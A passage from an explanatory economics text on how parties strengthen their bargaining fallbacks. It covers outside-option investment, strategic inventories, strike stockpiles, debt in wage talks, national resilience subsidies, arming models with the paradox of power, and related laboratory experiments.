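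If 80% of sellers are weak, the buyer would not pay 60% to every seller. In equilibrium, a quarter of the weak sellers imitate the strong ones. When the product is worth 6, the buyer offers only 20% in two cases out of three. A weak seller imitating a strong one accepts this offer, but a strong seller leaves, and they lose a sale that would have benefited both sides. This fits the earlier result that a hidden fallback can affect a party's expected payoff only if some worthwhile deals fail.

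Goldlücke and Schmitz therefore find that secrecy can make the buyer and seller together richer or poorer. It always helps the seller on average, which gives sellers a reason to learn their alternatives early and let buyers know they have. But the investment in this model also improves the product for the buyer. The paper leaves open the case in which the investment raises only the seller's outside value. Such spending could still be a signal, but more of it would no longer increase efficiency.

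### How much people spend on their outside options

In *Rent-seeking versus Productive Activities in a Multi-task Experiment*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Sonnemans (2006) studied the choice between productive and unproductive investment with 120 students in Amsterdam. A seller picked a level of each from 0 to 10 and paid the square of their sum, so more of one made the other more expensive. The seller and a buyer had 80 points to divide, plus 20 for each productive unit. An unproductive unit added nothing to this total but could raise the minimum the buyer had to pay the seller, though the buyer was free to pay more.

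In half of the sessions, only unproductive investment affected the minimum. A seller who expected the buyer to pay no more than the minimum should have made no productive investment. The table gives the averages for these sessions, with the theoretical prediction for unproductive investment in brackets.

| Minimum payment gained per unproductive unit | Unproductive investment | Productive investment | Seller's earnings | Buyer's earnings |
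|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 (0) | 3.19 | 12.1 | 113.5 |
| 4 | 0.86 (2) | 2.63 | 13.8 | 102.4 |
| 8 | 2.82 (4) | 1.60 | 17.5 | 72.7 |

Between the first row and the last, sellers gained about 5 points and buyers lost about 41. About 32 points of the joint loss of 35 came from productive investment that sellers no longer made, and very little came from higher spending. The example of the idle tools leaves out the loss from reduced productive investment.

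Sellers still wasted less than the theory predicted, partly because buyers voluntarily paid about 4 to 6 points more for each productive unit. In the other sessions, where the minimum included a quarter of the total, joint earnings fell by a similar amount, from 130 to 97.

Evidence from real markets is less direct. Oosterbeek and colleagues describe a 2004 study of American trucking by Baker and Hubbard. A driver who owns the truck has more reason to drive it carefully, but also more reason to look for other loads so as to get better terms from the dispatcher. When on-board computers made it easier to write contracts about careful driving, ownership shifted from drivers to dispatchers. This fits the theory, but the shift doesn't show how many hours drivers had spent looking for other loads or how much they gained.

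It is also hard to tell why someone chose a general-purpose asset. A worker who chooses a general qualification over firm-specific training may want leverage over an employer, or may expect to change jobs. Similarly, a firm may keep standard machines, which it could easily sell or use for other customers, to protect itself against a fall in orders rather than to gain leverage.

### When general-purpose investment is worthwhile

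The supplier's tools are a pure waste only because the aquarium always buys the unit. Suppose instead that, with probability q, the aquarium's plans change and it no longer has a use for the unit. The supplier then sells elsewhere and earns the full u. On average, raising u by 1 is worth q to the pair but q + ½(1 − q) to the supplier, because the supplier also gains leverage when the aquarium buys. With the same cost as before, the pair would be best off with u = 8q, but the supplier chooses u = 4(1 + q).

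If the plans change one time in four, the best level is 2, but the supplier chooses 5 and spends about 1.6 on tools that bring the pair only 1.25 on average. If they change half the time, the best level is 4 and the supplier chooses 6, but the pair is still 0.75 better off than with no tools. The pair breaks even when the chance of a change is one in three. Above that, the supplier still overspends, but banning the tools would leave the pair worse off.

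Joint ownership has the same drawback as a ban if the aquarium can veto outside sales even when it no longer wants the unit. A milder arrangement is for the customer to buy a minority stake in the supplier. *Bargaining, bonding, and partial ownership* (2000) models a supplier that can invest in serving one particular customer or in serving any customer, with uncertain returns on both. A stake can work better than a take-or-pay contract, which makes the customer pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. Under what the paper calls a natural assumption about bargaining power, the best stake is below 50%, so the supplier's other owners keep most of the profit from serving other customers.

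## Stockpiles, second suppliers and other preparations for a breakdown in talks

A party can also strengthen its fallback by building up a stock of finished goods or a cash reserve, or by finding a second supplier, so that it loses less each day without an agreement. The party can then hold out for longer, and the other side has to offer more from the start if it knows this.

Suppose a factory earns 100 a week before wages, and the firm and its workers are negotiating a contract for the next 50 weeks. Neither side earns anything during a strike, so under the split-the-surplus rule each gets 50 a week. Now suppose that before talks begin, the firm fills a warehouse with enough goods to earn 20 a week for as long as a strike could last. Its share rises to 20 + ½(80) = 60 a week, or 500 more over the contract. If the stock costs 200 to hold, the firm gains 300. The two sides settle immediately,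 so the firm never uses the stock in a strike. The workers lose 500, so the two sides together lose 200.

The size of a stockpile matters because it runs out. In *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, Cramton and Tracy (1994) modelled wage talks in which the cost of a strike changes as the firm uses up its inventory and the union uses up its strike fund. They found that the wage depends mostly on the threat each side can sustain in the long run, so two weeks' worth of goods may gain the firm very little if the workers can stay out for months.

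### Strategic inventories and second sources

Firms have many ordinary reasons to hold stock, such as slow deliveries and unpredictable demand. Anand, Anupindi and Bassok (2008) proved in *Strategic Inventories in Vertical Contracts* that a buyer dealing repeatedly with a single supplier does best to carry stock from one period to the next, even when none of these reasons applies.

In a simple two-season example, a shop can sell q units a season at a price of 340 − q, and its supplier has no production costs. If the shop can't store anything, the supplier charges 170 in both seasons. If storage costs 17 a unit, the supplier charges 178 in the first season, and the shop buys 40 more units than it sells. The shop then needs less from the supplier in the second season, so the supplier lowers its price to 130.

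The shop paid 195 for each stored unit, including storage, and could have bought the same unit later for 130. But the later price was that low only because the shop had the stock. Without it, the shop would have paid 170 for every unit it sold in the second season.

Stockpiling raises both firms' profits in this example. Over the two seasons the shop's profit rises from 14,450 to 14,986 and the supplier's from 28,900 to 29,988, because the shop sells more to its customers. If storage cost 51 a unit, the shop would still store 20 units but would earn only 14,414, less than it would without a warehouse. This is because the supplier expects the shop to stock up and charges more in the first season, and the shop can't credibly promise to leave its warehouse empty. The stock would lose its strategic value if the supplier could fix both seasons' prices in advance. *Forward Buying* notes that Anand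 and colleagues focused on contracts that let a manufacturer commit to its prices over time.

Making some of an input in-house can have a similar effect. In the model in *Strategic bi-sourcing* (Beladi and Mukherjee, 2008), a firm may profit from doing so even though its supplier can make the input more cheaply, because in-house production lowers the supplier's price.

Sometimes a seller gains by improving its customers' outside option. Suppose a computer maker would have to spend 30 designing a machine around a new chip, which would then be worth 100 to it. It fears hold-up by the chip's only seller, so it doesn't design the machine. If the seller first licenses a rival that can supply the chip for 60, the seller can't charge more than 60. The computer maker now gains 10 by designing the machine, and the seller earns something instead of nothing. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing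 as a Commitment*, show that a monopolist can profit from inviting later competition if its customers have large setup costs. If those costs are small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without the commitment.

A buyer who arranges a second supplier gains the option to switch later but reduces the future profit the first supplier can expect. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* weighs these two effects. The first supplier's expected profit affects how it acts early in the relationship, when the buyer needs it to invest in capacity.

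### Stocks before strikes

*Inventories and wage bargaining* (Leach, 1997) models wage talks in which a firm builds up stock even though nothing is uncertain. This lowers wages because further production is worth less to a firm that already has plenty to sell. The union ends up worse off, and the firm no better off. Strikes can occur even though both sides are fully informed, and they keep wages up by limiting the firm's stock.

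A stock helps a firm during a strike only if the firm can deliver the goods. Coles and Hildreth (1996), in *Wage Bargaining, Inventories, and Union Legislation*, show that if pickets can block deliveries, a larger stock raises the negotiated wage, because the firm has more goods it can't sell until it settles. Laws passed in Britain in 1980 and 1982 made effective picketing harder. Using data on firms from 1972 to 1990, Coles and Hildreth found that stocks had no significant effect on wages in unionised firms before 1982. After that, a 10% larger stock was associated with wages about 1% lower.

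Weak demand might explain part of this, since it leaves firms with unsold goods and holds wages down. Coles and Hildreth found the same relationship in non-union firms throughout the period, where strike leverage is a less obvious explanation. But weak demand doesn't easily explain why the relationship appeared in unionised firms only after the law changed.

The British government stockpiled coal at power stations before the miners' strike of 1984–85. In February 1981 it had planned to close coal mines but dropped the plan within a week, when a national strike seemed likely and coal stocks would not have lasted long. *A War of Position?* (Vinen 2019) uses government papers to show that the stockpiling that followed was at first meant to deter a strike rather than to win one. Some officials thought it worth exaggerating how much coal there was. One adviser compared being willing to fight the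 miners to having a nuclear bomb, which "you hope never to have to use".

Much of this coal was a surplus left by the recession. In History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost*, David Metz, a Department of Energy official during the strike, describes how the government used it. In the summers of 1981 to 1983, the electricity board moved coal from the pits, where it would be out of reach during a strike, to the power stations, and the government paid the extra cost. Vinen notes that Joe Gormley, the miners' leader until 1982, also wanted the board to buy large amounts of British coal, probably without realising that this might help the government outlast his members.

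At the end of October 1983, the pits and power stations held 58.1 million tonnes of coal, of which the electricity board had 30.7 million, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1984 vol 53 c536W* (1984). The stocks did not deter the miners, who went on strike the following March. By then, Metz writes, the power stations had 23 million tonnes, enough for about six months. But the government would have had to ration electricity well before the coal ran out, so its strong position would have lasted only about three months.

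The strike lasted almost a year. The government won because many miners, mostly in Nottinghamshire and the Midlands, kept working. Weekly coal deliveries to the electricity board rose from 300,000 tonnes in early April to 650,000 by September. The stock gave the government time to benefit from the split in the union. But Metz thinks the miners would have outlasted the stock if they had all stopped work.

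### Debt as a bargaining tool

A firm can also prepare for wage talks by borrowing, which reduces the surplus it has to share with the union. Suppose its shareholders and workers will split 100 equally. If the firm first borrows 40 and pays the money to its shareholders, it must later repay the lenders out of the 100, leaving 60 to split. The workers then get 30 instead of 50, and the shareholders get 30 on top of the 40 they already have.

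Matsa (2009), in *Capital Structure as a Strategic Variable*, found evidence that American firms take on debt to strengthen their bargaining position with unions. When an additional 10% of a firm's employees bargained collectively, its ratio of debt to firm value was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher on average. Unions may be more common at established, profitable firms that can carry more debt, so Matsa also looked at changes in the law. "Right-to-work" laws weaken unions by banning contracts that require employees to join a union or pay it fees. After states passed these laws in the 1950s, firms with concentrated labour markets reduced their debt ratios by up to half relative to similar firms elsewhere. Firms in industries with few union members did not seem to react.

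Debt also makes a strike more dangerous for the firm. When General Motors workers walked out in 2019, the rating agency Moody's warned that a strike of more than a week or two could reduce the company's debt to junk status. In the model in *Resilience in Collective Bargaining* (Avenancio-León, Piccolo and Pinto, 2023), more debt leaves less for the workers to claim, but it also lets a strike bankrupt the firm sooner, which gives shareholders a smaller share of what remains. Debt that falls due later never weakens the shareholders' position in the model and can strengthen it.

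Avenancio-León and colleagues matched 1,288 labour negotiations between 1986 and 2020 to 470 American firms. In negotiation years, firms' debt-to-assets ratio was 1.2 percentage points lower, about 4% below its average level. The reduction was mostly in debt due soon, and it was larger in firms with little cash or inventory. Firms with more long-term debt also gave smaller wage increases, but the researchers present this only as a correlation.

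These results are compatible with Matsa's. A firm that always faces a strong union may want a lot of debt, but as talks approach it has reason to pay off whatever would fall due during a strike. This could also help explain some inconsistent findings about what firms do when their workers unionise. *Debt Structure as a Strategic Bargaining Tool* (2026) notes that firms on average don't use debt strategically in response, but finds evidence that they do when it considers different types of debt separately.

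### National resilience and private firms

When governments bargain under the threat of war or a trade cut-off, their fallbacks depend partly on the decisions of private companies. Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, argues that those companies invest too little in resilience, which he defines by how little welfare a country would lose in a conflict. A chip factory at home would reduce that loss, so a rival would have to demand less. Kooi calls the government's better deal a national security externality, because the factory's owner can't charge anyone for it.

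He derives a subsidy to correct it. Let r_P be what a piece of capital earns in peace, r_C what it would earn in a conflict, and w the rival's bargaining weight, which is ½ if the two countries split the surplus equally. The best subsidy, as a fraction of the peacetime return, is

s = w(r_C / r_P − 1)

If a chip factory would earn 100 in peace and 180 in a conflict, the government should add ½(0.8) = 40% to the factory's peacetime return. The investor considers only the 100 because they expect the two countries to reach an agreement.

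The formula gives a larger subsidy to equipment that is useful when trade stops. Germany, for example, can import gas through a pipeline from Russia or a terminal that takes deliveries from many countries. The terminal should get the larger subsidy if Germany would use it to switch suppliers in a conflict. Kooi argues against using tariffs to protect domestic capacity, because a country can subsidise the capacity directly and still buy cheap imports. Cheap exports can also weaken a rival. If Russia sells gas cheaply, German firms may build factories that would be worth little without that gas.

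Kooi simulated a conflict over Taiwan and found that if trade collapsed only between Taiwan and the United States, semiconductors would be the American industry where added capacity was most valuable. He also estimated that the value of bringing production home in the most exposed industries rose more than fivefold between 1997 and 2017. These figures depend on the assumed conflict, and because nobody knows w, they can be used to rank industries but not to decide how large the subsidies should be.

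The model's advice is for one country and takes its rival's investments as given. The Hoover Institution's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) considers what happens when many countries try to depend less on a dominant power. Each country can benefit from doing so, but together they break up world trade and finance inefficiently. The damage need not be large, because countries could gain much of the same security by finding other sources for a few key inputs.

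### Rare earths and chips

In 2025 the United States and China each restricted something the other needed. In April, after American tariffs rose sharply, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which are used in motors and weapons. The same month, the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China, and in May it restricted sales of chip-design software. In July, after a deal to resume rare-earth shipments, it lifted the software restrictions and said it would allow H20 sales. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. In November China suspended those wider controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

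The United States was also improving its own position in case talks failed. China had long controlled the whole process of making magnets, and ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod* describes a deal with the mining company MP Materials that aims to bring that process, from mine to magnet, to the United States. Under the deal, the Defense Department bought a stake in the company in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price. In February 2026 the government announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals costing about $12 billion. Meanwhile, China was spending heavily on its own chip industry.

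The guaranteed price fits Kooi's argument, since a private investor would hesitate to compete with cheaper Chinese magnets just to improve the government's bargaining position. How much of this was meant as leverage is less clear. American chip controls began in 2022 with the stated aim of limiting China's military capabilities, and a country that has just lost access to magnets would want another source even if it never expected to negotiate again. The clearest sign of leverage is that each government relaxed its restrictions in exchange for concessions from the other.

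### Telling insurance from leverage

Most buffers both improve their owner's position in talks and protect it against shocks. Ruhl (2026), in *Rethinking Free Trade*, writes that a resilient economy needs access to critical inputs and the ability to increase production in a crisis. Even a country that nobody threatens therefore has a reason to hold stocks.

The risk of a breakdown affects the two motives differently. Suppose talks fail with probability q and a buffer raises its owner's fallback by one unit. That unit is worth q as insurance and ½(1 − q) as leverage, as with the supplier's tools. So if breakdowns become rarer, a party that wants only insurance should hold less, and one that wants only leverage should hold more. When Kooi allows for failed negotiations, he similarly finds that the best subsidy falls as conflict becomes more likely. A buffer may therefore be useful even during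 a long peace, because the country might have had to make larger concessions without it.

The labour contracts that Avenancio-León and colleagues studied usually last three to five years and expire on dates fixed in advance, so a change in debt just before they expire is unlikely to be a response to an unrelated shock. But a firm that only wanted to survive a strike would prepare at the same time. To distinguish that motive from an attempt to gain bargaining power, researchers also have to examine the terms of agreements reached without a strike. If the preparations are only insurance, they should leave those terms unchanged.

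Coles and Hildreth came close to such a test, because the picketing laws changed whether firms could use their stocks during a strike but did not make the stocks more useful against other shocks. A stronger test would compare firms affected by such a law with similar unaffected firms, and would include only wage agreements reached without a stoppage. Researchers could also check whether the union knew the stock's size, since a hidden stock is useful only as insurance.

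## Arming when the threat of conflict settles the division

Arming both improves one side's fallback and worsens its rival's, because weapons can be used to take the rival's goods. A stockpile helps its owner wait for better terms, but it can't be used that way. Economists use "arming" to mean any spending on the means of winning a conflict, including soldiers, lawyers and lobbyists. This spending always uses resources that could have produced something useful.

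In the standard model of this choice, known as guns versus butter, two sides each have 100 units of resources to divide between arms and production. Each unit put into production yields one unit of output. No court or police force protects property, so whoever wins a fight takes everything both sides have produced. A formula called a contest success function converts the two sides' arms into each side's chance of winning. In the simplest version, a side's chance equals its share of all the arms, so a side with 30 units of arms wins three times out of four against a side with 10.

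If the two sides buy G₁ and G₂ units of arms, they produce 200 − G₁ − G₂ between them, and side 1 can expect

V₁ = [G₁ / (G₁ + G₂)] × (200 − G₁ − G₂) = 200G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) − G₁

The right-hand side is the same as the payoff from Tullock's lottery, with a prize of 200 and tickets at 1 each. Side 1 keeps buying arms until another unit adds no more than it costs, which happens when

200G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)² = 1

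Side 2 faces the same condition with the subscripts exchanged, so both sides buy the same amount of arms, G. Solving 200/(4G) = 1 gives G = 50, so each side spends half its resources on arms. Together they produce 100 instead of 200, and each can expect 50 instead of 100.

Both sides would be better off with fewer arms, but neither wants to cut back alone. If each bought only 10 units, each could expect 90. But if one bought 35 instead, it could expect about 121 and its rival only 34. The incentive to buy more arms disappears when each side has 50. Moving one more unit from production to arms would then raise a side's chance of winning by about half a percentage point, which is worth about half a unit when total output is 100. This gain is offset by the side's half share of the one-unit loss in total output.

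The economist Trygve Haavelmo published the first model of this kind in 1954, but it had little influence. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace an early form of the current model to Jack Hirshleifer's 1988 work. In 1992 Stergios Skaperdas extended it to more general kinds of production, including cases where each side's contribution makes the other's more productive. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that economists still give conflict too little attention. In their view, conflict costs considerably more than the traditional estimates of deadweight costs, the losses taxes or monopolies cause by discouraging worthwhile trades.

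Few countries spend close to half of their resources on arms. The model's figure is so high partly because the two sides contest everything they produce. If they were fighting over a fixed prize of 20 and the rest of their property was secure, each would spend only 5 units, as in Tullock's lottery.

### Arming before a settlement

So far the sides have fought, and fighting has destroyed nothing. Suppose instead that a war would destroy half of all output. If both sides expect to fight, each still spends 50 on arms, because the destruction halves both the gain from another unit of arms and the loss from producing less. Together they produce 100, the war destroys 50, and each can expect 25.

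With so much to lose, the sides have good reason to settle after they have armed. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the effect of settling on arming depends on how the sides expect to divide the output. If each side's share will equal its chance of winning, another unit of arms gains it exactly as much as before, so each side again spends 50 on arms and gets 50. Settling saves what the war would have destroyed, but the sides waste the same amount on arms.

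Arming falls if they split the surplus. Let B be total output and p₁ side 1's chance of winning. Side 1's fallback is what it could expect from a war, ½p₁B. Peace saves the other half of B, and side 1 gets half of that saving, so its payoff is

½p₁B + ¼B

Only half of the output is now divided according to arms, and the other half is shared equally. Another unit of arms therefore has half its former effect on a side's share, while the cost in lost production is unchanged. More generally, let f be the fraction of output that would survive a war. When both sides have G units of arms, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by 1/(4G). Since total output is 200 − 2G, the side stops buying arms when

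f(200 − 2G) / (4G) = ½

The left-hand side is the gain from the larger share, and the right-hand side is the side's half of the lost unit of output. Solving for G gives

G = 100 × f / (1 + f)

Each side therefore spends a fraction f/(1 + f) of its resources on arms. With f = ½, that comes to about 33 units.

| What both sides expect, if war destroys half of output | Arms per side | Total output before any war | Each side's payoff |
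|---|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| Settlement in proportion to the chance of winning | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Settlement that splits the surplus | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| Enforceable disarmament | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Both sides still arm in peacetime because the settlement depends on what each could get by fighting. Suppose both promised to disarm and one secretly kept a single unit of arms. That side would be certain to win a war, so it would get about 149 when they split the surplus, and its rival would get about 50. Under anarchy, nobody can enforce the promise. Each side's weapons also protect the settlement by deterring the other side from breaking it to take more.

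The more destructive a war would be, the less the sides spend on arms. If 90% of output would survive, each spends about 47 and ends up with 53. If only 10% would survive, each spends about 9 and ends up with 91. But these figures assume that the sides always settle, and if they failed to, war would destroy far more in the second case. Spending on arms also depends on the rule for dividing the output. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, find that evenly matched sides arm less under rules that give fallbacks less weight.

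Something similar can happen when the two sides hire lawyers instead of arming. *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) cites a study of labour arbitration in New Jersey by Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues. The procedure did not require lawyers, and they did not raise either side's payoff, but eventually both sides hired them.

The prospect of future dealings could support an agreement to limit arms, just as it can restrain hold-up. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that it can also have the opposite effect. Robert Powell found in 1993 that the sides could have more incentive to arm when they care more about the future. In some models, the future even makes them prefer war to a settlement.

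### How decisive arms are

A small advantage in arms can matter a great deal in one conflict and very little in another. The usual way to allow for this is to add an exponent m, known as the decisiveness of conflict, to the contest success function:

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

A side with twice as many arms as its rival wins 59% of the time if m is ½, 67% if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2. When m is higher, arms are more decisive and each unit raises the chance of winning by more, so both sides buy more. If they expect to fight, each spends a fraction m/(1 + m) of its resources on arms, which is a third, a half or two thirds in these three cases. Since they spend equally, neither gains an advantage from the extra arms.

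If the sides settle and split the surplus, the fraction becomes fm/(1 + fm), so arming depends only on the product fm. A weapon that was twice as decisive but let half as much survive a war would not change arming.

The formula questionably implies that a side with no arms is certain to lose to a rival with even one unit, so complete disarmament can't last in this model. Another common contest success function makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of their ratio, so an unarmed side still has some chance. If a side that spent all 100 of its units on arms would win only 73% of the time against an unarmed rival, the first unit of arms would raise its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. With 200 units of output at stake, that is worth half a unit, and the side's share of the lost production is also half a unit. Neither side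 would gain by being the first to arm, so both would spend nothing on arms.

Whether some arming is inevitable therefore depends partly on how arms affect the chance of winning a war, and there is little evidence on this. In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of the functions that describe this relationship. Clarke and Sopher mention that Sung-Ha Hwang tried to calibrate one in 2009 using historical conflicts.

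### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, pointed out that a poorer side often gains ground on a richer one because it has reason to put relatively more of its resources into fighting. The richer side therefore may not outspend the poorer one or take most of the output.

Suppose one side has 140 units and the other has 60, and a side's chance of winning is again its share of the arms. Total resources are still 200, and whether another unit of arms is worth buying depends on that total, not on who owns it. Both sides therefore buy 50 units of arms. The richer side produces 90 and the poorer side 10, and each can expect half of the 100 units produced. Most of what the poorer side can win comes from its rival's production, so fighting is relatively more rewarding for it than producing. Hirshleifer called this complete equality the strong form of the paradox of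 power. In the weak form, the gap narrows but does not close.

The table gives this case and three variations. Fighting destroys nothing except in the second row, where it would destroy half of output and the sides settle by splitting the surplus. Each cell lists the richer side's figure first.

| Resources | Decisiveness (m) | Arms | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140, 60 | 1 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
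| 140, 60, with a settlement | 1 | 33, 33 | 67, 67 |
| 180, 20 | 1 | 43, 20 | 94, 43 |
| 140, 60 | 5 | 76, 60 | 49, 15 |

In the second row, the poorer side ends up with more than the 60 it could have produced in safety, so it would lose by agreeing to enforceable property rights unless it were compensated. In the third row, which shows the weak form, the poorer side has too few resources to match its rival's arms, so it puts everything into arms and produces nothing. It still more than doubles what it started with, while the richer side loses almost half.

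The last row shows one way the paradox can fail. When arms are very decisive, the poorer side lacks the resources to match the richer side's spending on them, and a modest lead is enough for the richer side to win about three quarters of the time. The richer side starts with 70% of the resources and ends up with 76% of the output. As Hirshleifer found, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough. It still loses in absolute terms, because the two sides now produce only 64 units in total.

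Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe other conditions that weaken the paradox. If people dislike risk, or if the two sides' resources are more productive when combined, the richer side buys more arms and is more likely to win. The poorer side may still improve its position somewhat relative to the richer side.

Differences in productivity can leave the more productive side with less. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources again, but side 1 produces two units of output from each unit and side 2 produces one. Side 1 then gives up twice as much output for each unit it puts into arms, so it puts in 44 units and side 2 puts in 62. Side 1 can expect about 62 units of output and side 2 about 88, although side 1 would have had twice as much as side 2 if their property had been secure. This gives a side less reason to become more productive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why,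 for much of history, the greatest rewards went to people such as kings and knights, whose power rested on force.

### Laboratory experiments on arming

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experimental sessions with 279 participants. Without bargaining, participants divided their resources between a joint productive investment and a contest over the proceeds, with two levels of decisiveness. Their choices were much closer to the self-interested prediction than to the cooperative outcome that would have made the group richest. According to Clarke and Sopher, the results also supported the paradox of power, and participants put more into conflict when it was more decisive.

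The participants cooperated a little more than predicted, especially when they kept the same partner throughout. They also cooperated more in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. Durham and colleagues suggest that participants were learning to cooperate, which the one-shot model leaves out.

Clarke and Sopher added bargaining. Their 107 participants, mostly economics and business students at Rutgers University, each played 12 periods. Each pair began a period with five units each, or with seven for one and three for the other. They could spend whole units on arms or put them into a common pot, to which the researchers added one unit. Each then demanded part of the pot. If the demands together exceeded the pot, either could accept the part the other hadn't demanded. If neither did, a lottery based on their arms gave one of them the whole pot.

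With five units each, participants should have bought three units of arms, and they bought 3.33 on average, not a statistically significant difference. With unequal resources, both should again have bought three, but the richer participants bought 4.38 on average and the poorer ones 2.12. At those averages, the richer side would win about 67% of the time, which is close to its 70% share of the resources, whereas the strong form of the paradox implies an equal chance. The poorer participants spent a larger fraction of their resources on arms, about 71% compared with 63%, which gives the weak form some support.

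Making arms more decisive had little effect in this experiment. Under a second formula that rewarded extra arms more, participants with five units each should have bought four units of arms. They bought 3.28, about the same as before. This result fits poorly with the earlier finding of Durham and colleagues, and people may not respond to decisiveness as reliably as the theory assumes.

Participants were also more willing to settle than Clarke and Sopher had predicted. A lottery destroyed nothing, so someone who cared only about average winnings had no reason to accept less than its expected value. No division in whole units could give both sides at least that much, yet 40% of periods ended without a lottery. Generosity or dislike of risk might explain this, but a separate test of attitudes to risk did not predict who would compromise.

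The chance to bargain may also have restrained arming. Clarke and Sopher's participants with equal resources overspent only slightly, while 28 of 30 contest experiments in a review they cite, by Roman Sheremeta, found significant overspending. But Clarke and Sopher did not run a version without bargaining for comparison, and participants with only five units had little room to overspend.

In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues tested how the damage from fighting affects arming. In their experiment, 108 George Mason University students played in pairs for a resource worth 100 experimental dollars each round. Each student bought up to five units of arms in the first round, then chose whether to fight or to share the resource in proportion to arms. Fighting eliminated the loser from all later rounds, so the winner no longer had to pay for arms. Pairs that shared had to pay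 for their arms again every round. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another.

A fight destroyed a fixed 10 dollars of the resource in some games and 10 dollars for every unit of arms in others. The researchers also varied the price of arms.

| Damage from a fight | Price of a unit of arms | Arms predicted | Arms bought | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 5 | 3.85 | 72.4% |
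| Fixed | 30 | 3 | 2.65 | 69% |
| Grows with arms | 10 | 2 | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| Grows with arms | 30 | 1 | 1.99 | 55% |

As predicted, participants bought fewer arms and fought less often when arms made fighting more destructive. This supports the f/(1 + f) formula only indirectly, because participants could not split the surplus, and in two of the games each extra unit of arms also made a fight more destructive. Participants bought fewer arms than predicted when the prediction was high and more when it was low, perhaps because some simply chose numbers near the middle of the range.

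With the average purchase in the third row, a pair that never fought in these games would have spent about 61 dollars on arms in every round to divide 100. A higher price reduced the number of arms but made an armed peace more expensive, and participants then fought more often in the games with growing damage. Smith and colleagues rounded losses up to zero, which may have encouraged some of the fighting at the higher price. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that making arms more expensive will always make peace more likely.

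In these experiments, people had already bought their arms when they got the chance to settle. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-payments and the costs of conflict*, instead let one side offer the other a payment before the conflict, when a deal could still spare both sides the cost of competing. In theory, a binding offer should always succeed, on terms that strongly favour the side making it. Binding offers did reduce conflict in the laboratory, but recipients rejected 30% of them, and the offers were more equal than predicted. Non-binding offers should have had no effect, but according to Clarke and Sopher they also reduced conflict.

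An imbalance of power can make it harder to agree, depending on how the parties bargain. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) assigned participants equal or unequal fighting strengths and compared two ways of reaching a settlement. When participants made their own demands, conflict was more likely if their strengths were unequal. Settlements tended to favour the stronger side, but participants with unequal strengths were less certain what the other would demand. When participants could only accept or reject a division proposed from outside, the imbalance did not affect the likelihood of conflict. An outside proposal may therefore be more useful when one side is much stronger. Because participants did not choose their own strengths, the experiment could not show whether people would spend less on arms if they expected such a proposal.

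## How the rule for dividing gains changes spending on threats

Spending on a threat before talks is worthwhile only if the threat changes the settlement. Under the split-the-surplus rule, a party gains half of any amount by which it raises its own fallback or lowers the other side's. If the parties expected to split everything equally whatever their fallbacks, threats would gain them nothing. Other rules lie between these extremes, so parties with the same weapons and prize may spend very different amounts depending on the rule they expect.

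Nash's 1953 theory of threats leaves out this spending because the parties choose from actions already open to them. Kalai and Kalai (2011) illustrate the theory in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* with two hot-dog vendors in a beach town, here called Ana and Ben. Each can sell at the beach, which has 200 customers a day, or at the airport, which has 80. Ana earns $3 per customer and Ben earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The table gives their daily profits in dollars, with Ana's first.

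| | Ben at the airport | Ben at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Ana at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, Ana and Ben both go to the beach and earn 400 in total. They would earn 680 if Ben went to the airport, so Ana has reason to pay him to go there. Under the formula ½(T + d₁ − d₂), each vendor wants the threat that most improves their own fallback relative to the other's, which for both is going to the beach. The fallbacks are then 300 for Ana and 100 for Ben, so Ana ends up with 440 and Ben with 240, including 160 that Ana pays him.

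These threats are free, because both vendors can already go to the beach. Suppose Ben needs a permit to sell there. Without it, he can only go to the airport and earn 80. With it, he gets 240 for staying away, so he would pay up to 160 a day for a permit he would never use. If the permit costs 100, Ben gains 60 and Ana loses 160. Anbarci and colleagues point out that Nash let the threats vary but kept the set of possible agreements fixed. That set shrinks when parties have to pay for their threats, because they have less to share.

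### Three rules for dividing disputed land

In Anbarci and colleagues' model, two sides claim the same land. Each side first divides its labour between guns and farming. The two sides then divide the land by a rule that both expected from the start. They could instead fight for all of it, and their guns would determine each side's chance of winning. Each extra field adds less to a side's output than the one before, so both prefer a guaranteed half of the land to an even chance of the whole.

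Two of the three rules compared in the model use a side's ideal payoff, which is the most it could get while leaving the other side no worse off than in a war.

- **Split-the-surplus:** both sides gain the same amount over their fallbacks.
- **Equal sacrifice:** both sides fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** both sides get the same fraction of the way from their fallback to their ideal payoff.

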